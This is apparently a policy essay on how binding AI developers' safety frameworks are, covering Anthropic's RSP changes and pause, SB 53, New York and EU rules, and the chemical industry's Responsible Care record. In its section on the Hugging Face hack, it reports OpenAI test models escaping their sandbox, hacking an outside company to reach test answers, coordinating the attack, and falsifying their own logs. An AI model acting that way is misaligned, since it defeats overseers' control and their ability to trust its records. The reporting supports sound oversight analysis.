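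This bears on the charge that institutions relabel duties as optional. Anthropic did move some standards from what it would do to what everyone should do. That alone does not prove the charge, because Luther's complaint was about duties that people already had. If the pause was only ever a generous offer, withdrawing it did not relabel a duty. The change to the affirmative case on automated research is harder to defend this way. Anthropic had accepted it as a requirement, the requirement itself did not mention rivals, and the company dropped it when it was close to applying.

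### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Both companies also kept control of amendments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides, and the board can overrule the decision. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind said it expected the document to evolve and gave no outside body a say in the changes.

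In those versions, neither framework promised the public any notice before a change took effect. Anthropic's policy is slightly more definite, requiring the company to record what has changed and publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. The company can still announce a change and apply it on the same day.

Rivals' conduct could loosen both frameworks too. OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. DeepMind said more broadly, and with fewer conditions, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.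 By early 2026, all three companies had safety frameworks that let competitors' behaviour affect their own standards.

### Who can release a developer?

A person can be released from a vow only if there is a good reason and someone else decides to release them. Anthropic publishes its reasons for each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, often at length and including facts that embarrass it, but it doesn't need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

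Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the board governs the company that made the promise, its approval is the company's own decision. The trust looks more like an independent authority, and Anthropic has strengthened it. Since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers, and it must also consent before the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. But the trust only has a right to be consulted on changes to the policy itself, though Anthropic could have given it a veto over those too.

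The remaining candidates have even less power. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. These arrangements help people notice when the company breaks its current rules, but they are little use if it changes the rules first, because then there is no breach to report. The charge of self-release therefore fits the RSP closely, although not every change has weakened the policy. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to disclose where it has redacted a Risk Report.

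Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must defend the safety of their systems and which defences are good enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the company's position is a reason to hurry. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether such an industry should police itself at all.

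### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

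Anthropic has now delayed a model because the safeguards were not ready, which is the same reasoning as in the pledge it had dropped nine months earlier. No pledge required the delay, but the company had kept the option to pause, and in April it had added a sentence to the RSP confirming that it could do so whenever it saw fit. Williams and Freund had doubted that it would pause even with a pledge in place.

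When Anthropic delayed the training, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced his company to pause training in the summer.

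Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research, which also makes AI more capable, so the delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

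Lifland expects a larger effect from another measure that Anthropic is trying out, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait would recur with each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. But these figures measure only lost speed. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work by an enlarged safety staff could be worth more than a delay of two or three days.

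Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, using the name Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news could have caused the rise.

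In Catholic terms, Anthropic followed a counsel once, like the merchant who gave away half his savings, and is not bound to do so again. ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has not published a test for being satisfied, so outsiders cannot say in advance what would count as starting too soon.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, had raised this problem in September, when Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work. He told Fortune (2026) that the change was a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. Amodei partly agrees. He calls the company's recent measures first steps that he hopes "to formalize over time", and he wants the government to be able to block training of models that pose an unacceptable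 risk. The government cannot yet do this, so Anthropic will decide in January whether its new security is good enough, and a rival that does not delay will gain six weeks on it.

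## How far the law now makes developers keep what they publish

In February 2026, Anthropic needed nobody's permission to drop its pledge to pause, even though California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks. SB 53 requires every large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, but the developer writes that framework and can change it later. How tightly SB 53 binds a company therefore depends on the law's rules about contents, amendments and penalties.

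### Whom and what SB 53 covers

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations counts fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that has trained or started training a model above that threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

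The framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

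A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches:

- using national and international standards and accepted industry practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- reducing the risks that the tests reveal
- reviewing the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
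- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

This list sets the subjects a company must write about, but the company decides what to say about them. SB 53 does not define how much risk is too much or require a company to promise to hold back a model that crosses the company's threshold. In that respect, the law requires less than the companies had already promised in Seoul. CSIS reports that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but the final text left it out. A developer now has to disclose only the extent to which it involved outside evaluators.

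There is a case for leaving so much open. Ziosi and colleagues write that governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to improve later rules with evidence from the companies, which hold much of the expertise. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still counted the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California had to make, so the state could yet ask for more detail.

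### What a developer must do once it has published

A large developer must publish its framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it. If a company has written that it will test a model every three months, missing a test breaks the law even if nobody is harmed.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the release, which its voluntary pledges did not clearly forbid. SB 53 would now forbid that delay for any model above the computing threshold. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, so Google could argue that an experimental release does not count. That argument would be weak for a model that the public was using for everyday tasks.

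The rule on amendments is looser. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and no official judges whether the justification is good. The text does not require advance notice either, so a company could apparently adopt a weaker rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and publish the change by 31 March. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it allows no such delay.

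SB 53 also bans two kinds of "materially false or misleading statement". No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it is carrying out and complying with its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so good faith does not excuse a company that has broken its framework.

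A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, although fines for several violations could add up. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the reduction among a series of late changes, along with the good-faith exemption. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but faces no fine under that clause.

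The attorney general has to learn of a violation before acting on it, and much of the evidence will be inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation or a grave danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs. If these protections work, they may do more to expose violations of a company's framework than the documents it must publish.

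### How this differs from a vow

A large developer in California must publish a framework, whereas a monk chooses whether to take a vow. After publishing, however, the developer has more freedom than the monk, because it can change its framework whenever it likes and he cannot release himself from his vow.

Aquinas set two conditions for leaving a vow, a good reason and someone else's decision. SB 53 keeps only part of the first, because a company has to give a reason but nobody has the power to reject it. A company can still abandon its commitments openly, but it may not break its framework and then explain that circumstances had changed. It has to amend the text first and publish the amendment within a month. Anthropic made a similar claim for the law when it wrote that developers could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly".

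Unlike a vow, a framework need not go beyond what the company was already required to do. The company can commit only to its existing practices, and the law will bind it to those.

This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make commitments less specific. Suppose one developer promises to finish its tests within three months and another promises to test at suitable intervals. Both have addressed testing, but if each takes three months and three days, only the first has clearly broken the law. If the testing deadline that Anthropic once missed by three days had been in a framework under SB 53, the company's admission would have been evidence for the attorney general. Religious orders had a related problem, since detailed rules give members more ways to sin, and the Dominicans did not treat every breach of their rules as a sin.

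Several things weaken the incentive to publish a thin framework. A framework has to contain "documented technical and organizational protocols", so the attorney general could argue that a statement of good intentions doesn't qualify. Anyone can compare one company's document with another's, and a company that deletes a firm promise has to explain the change publicly. The fines are also small enough that a rich company might accept the risk of making specific commitments. Comparing versions could show whether frameworks have become thinner since January 2026, but until someone does so, the effect of this plausible incentive is unproven.

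A company that wants to avoid the choice can write two documents, one with the commitments it is willing to be sued over and the other with its more ambitious aims.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic largely separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. On 19 December 2025, it became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic said the RSP would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

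The two documents overlap a good deal. Anthropic says the FCF covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in SB 53, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework sets out tiers of model capability in each area, the safeguards that apply, and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years, under the RSP and in the safety reports it publishes with new models.

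The RSP now mainly adds recommendations for the whole industry, dated safety goals, Risk Reports with outside review, and promises about when to wait for competitors. Anthropic's description of the FCF mentions none of these, yet they best support a claim to a higher standard than the law's. If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report or broke its promise to delay, the attorney general could not fine it for non-compliance unless the FCF contained the same promise or the RSP itself counted as a framework under SB 53.

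The RSP might count as a framework under SB 53, which defines a framework by its contents, as written protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP fits that definition quite well, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has said plainly which document that is. That reading seems more natural, but a court would have to decide.

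The separation made little difference when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February. The company published the new text and its reasons for the changes on the day they took effect, which is more than SB 53 would have required. Even if the pledge to pause had been in the FCF, Anthropic could have deleted it in the same way.

The ban on misleading statements does apply to the RSP, because it covers anything a frontier developer says, in any document, about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If Anthropic reported that it was logging all critical development work, as its plan in the RSP requires, when it was not, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could then seek a fine, even though the plan itself is voluntary.

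SB 53 is harder to enforce against promises about the future. If a company says it will delay a dangerous model, means it, and later changes its mind, the original statement was not false. The attorney general would have to show that the company never intended to keep its promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after giving it up. A promise with an exception in a footnote, like Anthropic's old pledge to pause, is even harder to challenge, because the company could argue that it had disclosed the exception and that its description was therefore reasonable. A developer can therefore abandon its voluntary standard without violating SB 53, as long as it doesn't lie about it.

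Anthropic can defend keeping two documents. If it could have been fined for breaching any sentence of the RSP, it might have removed the experimental parts, and the public would have learned less about its plans. Keeping the documents separate also makes it clear which promises are legally enforceable. But a reader who knows only that Anthropic is subject to a safety law and publishes a demanding policy could easily assume that the law enforces the policy.

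### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI separated its legal and voluntary commitments less sharply, and in February 2026 it became the first company publicly accused of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might enable serious cyberattacks.

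For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. That would violate SB 53, which now required the company to follow its framework.

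OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model.

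The Midas Project objected to both parts of this answer. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The watchdog pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

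If OpenAI's safety report only explained what its framework had always meant, OpenAI broke no rule, provided that its judgment about autonomy was sound. If the report changed that meaning, it materially modified the framework, and OpenAI had to publish a revised version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little.

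Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no similar rule, so it remains open whether a developer should benefit from its own vague drafting. If it does, developers have more reason to write less, because a vague rule would protect them better than a precise one even after they are accused of breaking it.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the office took the matter up. This dispute could go to court, unlike the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only if the attorney general sues.

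### The hack that nobody had to report

A more serious event that summer exposed a different gap. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a system it believed was isolated. The models found a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently looking for the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack.

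SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to the committee's analysis, late changes to the bill had narrowed these categories to incidents that actually did harm.

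One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" does not clearly exclude what happened at OpenAI, although KQED reads it that way. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but some of the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. A stricter official might have treated that as deceiving the developer, which the test was not designed to elicit.

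OpenAI had to follow its framework whether or not the incident was reportable, because a framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. But outsiders have little means of checking compliance. The researchers OpenAI allowed to investigate agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state later that month to strengthen it.

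### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer that complies with one law should have little new to write for the other.

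The bill that New York's legislature first passed went much further, banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the ban had survived, New York would have made the most important promise from Seoul a legal duty. Instead, both states required companies to describe their limits but let them decide what those limits were.

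The RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, whereas SB 53 gives them 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, and may consider new reporting or publication requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An outside authority could therefore add to a developer's duties, which under SB 53 would normally take a new law. But the RAISE Act lacks California's whistleblower protections for employees.

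New York has started preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that on 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

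Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo yearly independent audits. These could answer the question Bauer-Kahan raised in California, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it wrote. However, an audit against the company's own framework will not show whether the framework was demanding enough. The first audits are more than a year away.

### The EU's optional code

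The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the European Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Meta's refusal to sign in July 2025 did not exempt it from any of them.

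The code calls for much the same kind of document as SB 53. A sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code's safety chapter has sections on identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and estimating when models will reach the next tier of danger. CSIS finds that the European rules are broader than the American state laws, applying to smaller models and to additional harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

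This arrangement is the closest in AI law to the Catholic doctrine as Aquinas taught it, in which the counsels are optional means to the charity that God commands of everyone. A developer that declines the code must still reduce the risks, just as a Christian who declines the counsels is still bound to charity, so Luther's charge that a duty has become optional does not apply here. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty. A California developer that has followed its framework, published its reports and told the truth has complied with the law, even if its framework was too weak to prevent a disaster.

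The European duty is broad, however, and somebody has to decide when a risk has been reduced enough. As enacted, the AI Act let the Commission start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than California or New York can demand. Only actual cases will show how strictly the Commission judges a company's own account of its risks.

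### What is enforceable in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What it requires of a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 | Assess and reduce serious risks, by following the code or in another adequate way |
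| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework like California's and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start a year later | Adopt a risk framework and undergo yearly independent audits |
| Anthropic's RSP and the pledges made to the White House, in Seoul and in Paris | Voluntary | Nothing by themselves, although laws on deception still apply to what companies say about them |

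### Deception law

Laws against deceiving consumers are much older than AI and do not depend on how much computing power a company used. They let a state sue a company over its public statements even when no law required the company to make them.

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation. That is a hundredth of California's maximum, but the total depends on how a court counts violations and could be large for a product with many users. The attorney general is pursuing the case "in the public interest", so the state does not have to wait for customers to sue.

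These laws have the same weakness as SB 53's ban on misleading statements. They punish a company for giving people a false impression, but not for having a low standard or openly lowering it.

After the Hugging Face hack, attorneys general examined OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company on behalf of several states and faulted it for failing to confirm that its testing system was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, notes that Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it had to accept security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model.

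That agreement is closer to a vow than anything in SB 53, because OpenAI made its promises to someone outside the company and normally cannot cancel a binding agreement on its own. OpenAI made them less freely than a monk makes his vows, since it wanted Bonta's approval for the restructuring. Other developers have not needed such approval, and a state has no obvious way to get the same promises from them without passing a law.

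## What developers gain by claiming a higher standard

OpenAI accepted binding security commitments in 2025 because it wanted California to approve its restructuring. A company that makes a voluntary pledge gets nothing so definite in return, but customers and employees may trust it more, officials may let it help write the rules, and the public may see less need for them.

A more careful company deserves more trust, so these benefits are not suspicious in themselves. The charge of undeserved standing applies only if a company gets more credit than its conduct justifies, and the charge that the higher standard excuses the lower one applies only if the pledge helps to keep the law weak or loosely enforced. Joint AI safety pledges date only from 2023, so their record is too short to settle either point. The American chemical industry has run a voluntary safety programme since 1989, and researchers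 have measured its members' conduct and what they gained.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 3,000 people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster hurt the whole industry. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, finds that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

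The chemical industry's main trade association launched its programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* had much in common with the Seoul commitments. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress every year. The pollution code required continuing cuts in waste of no specified size, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

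King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government to test the programme. They studied 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from one of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That second result is less secure, because companies' performance did not change significantly when they joined or left. The programme may therefore have had no effect on emissions, and King and Lenox found no evidence that it reduced them.

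The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after the programme began. But the faster progress came from companies outside the programme, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would make them seem to pollute more than they did.

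Members did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme lowered the estimate to 0.66. Both estimates favour the programme, so its members had earned at least some of their standing.

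The difference between emissions and accidents may be explained by who is harmed. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, companies kept the part of the pledge that also served their own interests.

### What outside certification added

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that after some initial resistance, the association responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and setting up a system for disciplining companies that broke the codes. King thought the early results were encouraging.

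Later studies did not support this. Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory for members in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that on average certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

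One possible explanation is that the codes auditors used to check companies set no level of performance. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste reduction programme even if the programme achieves little. Alternatively, members may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent, leaving certification little to improve.

The American Chemistry Council still presents its audits as a strength. According to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them. The council reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while those of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, though 14% more facilities now report hazardous air pollutants. Without figures for other companies, these numbers do not show what the programme contributed.

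The certification studies are a warning for Illinois, whose law will require yearly audits of AI developers. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report was more demanding than a check of procedures, because METR could disagree with the company about how dangerous its models were.

### Trust from investors, customers and staff

Responsible Care changed how investors reacted to accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days.

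Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss rose to about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the drop, and found that the time since the disaster did not account for it.

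Investors became calmer mainly about accidents at member companies. But when a member had an accident, this calm helped non-members' shares as much as other members', so companies that had made no promises also benefited from the members' reputation.

Barnett and King think investors stayed calm because the member companies were open. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about their risks and coordinated their response after an accident. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, though he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. The members had earned investors' confidence if it was a response to better information and fewer accidents, but investors were wrong if they assumed that members also polluted less.

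There is less evidence about customers. Neil Malhotra, a political economist, writes in a Stanford GSB article (2019) that researchers disagree about whether customers reward responsible companies, since some studies find that customers care mostly about price. Employees may care more, especially those who joined an AI company because of its safety policy, but it is hard to separate the effects of a pledge from those of pay, prestige or interesting work.

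A better test of undeserved credit is whether a company loses anything when it abandons its standard. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline and was still welcome to sign the Paris Call. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Critics complained, but nine months later the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The pledge may never have mattered much to investors, but if it did bring Anthropic credit, there is little sign that the company lost much by dropping it.

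### Weaker enforcement and weaker demand for law

A voluntary programme can also affect how officials enforce the law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied the US workplace safety agency's inspections, mainly planned ones, which are the only kind that a facility's current performance does not trigger. Members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Members' overall chance of an inspection did not fall, because the agency also inspects for other reasons, such as accidents.

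This comes close to what Bonhoeffer described, since companies that professed a higher standard faced less scrutiny under the ordinary one. An inspector could defend the lighter scrutiny as a sensible use of time if members had fewer accidents. That defense would be harder to make for pollution, because King and Lenox found no improvement there.

Voluntary programmes can also reduce support for legislation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that might press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies restrained themselves voluntarily. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

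Malhotra and his colleagues see this as a source of corporate power that people tend to overlook because research on business influence has focused on lobbying. A company may go beyond the law to persuade people that stricter rules are unnecessary, but sincere voluntary measures can have the same effect. In the experiments, voluntary measures also influenced activists and officials, who knew the subject better than most voters.

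But voluntary action can also increase support for law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of changes in corporate practice, like a switch to cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry. Announcing such a change could raise support for legislation requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement may alert people to a problem they had not considered a matter for the law.

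The two findings may be compatible. People may conclude that a modest programme has dealt with the problem if the whole industry adopts it, whereas a single company that adopts a practice shows that it is affordable and makes competitors look bad for refusing. If so, joint pledges such as those at the White House and in Seoul are more likely to weaken demand for AI law than one developer's stricter policy is. This is a guess, and both sets of studies measured opinions, not whether any law passed.

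Even when a law follows, it may arrive later. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of how activism, self-regulation and law affect one another, finds that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delays. The savings may justify the delays in a stable industry, but waiting is riskier with AI because the models can change a great deal while legislators see whether companies keep their word.

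### What carries over to AI

Like the chemical companies, AI developers have a strong reason to protect a shared reputation, because a serious accident at one company may well lead legislators to restrict them all. The developers' pledges also let them set their own targets and mostly carry no penalties.

The chemical evidence is less useful in other respects. The law required chemical plants to report their emissions, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Few industries publish such figures, and King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no agreed measure of how much danger an AI developer creates, so a company could keep unearned credit for longer.

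Frontier AI also involves far fewer companies, and many people know them by name. Each has more of its own reputation to lose than an obscure solvent maker, and less to gain from going unnoticed among its peers. Having few members can also make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one that American nuclear plant operators ran after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which the sociologist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. It had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and a federal agency could step in if an operator ignored its peers. AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, and no federal safety law backs their pledges.

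The timing also differs. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care when pollution laws already bound them, while developers made their first joint AI pledges before there were comparable laws on frontier models. If a pledge makes the public less eager for regulation, it could do more damage while legislators are still deciding whether to act. But the experiments concerned environmental rules, and people may trust AI companies' promises less than participants trusted the promises in those experiments.

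### A seat at the drafting table

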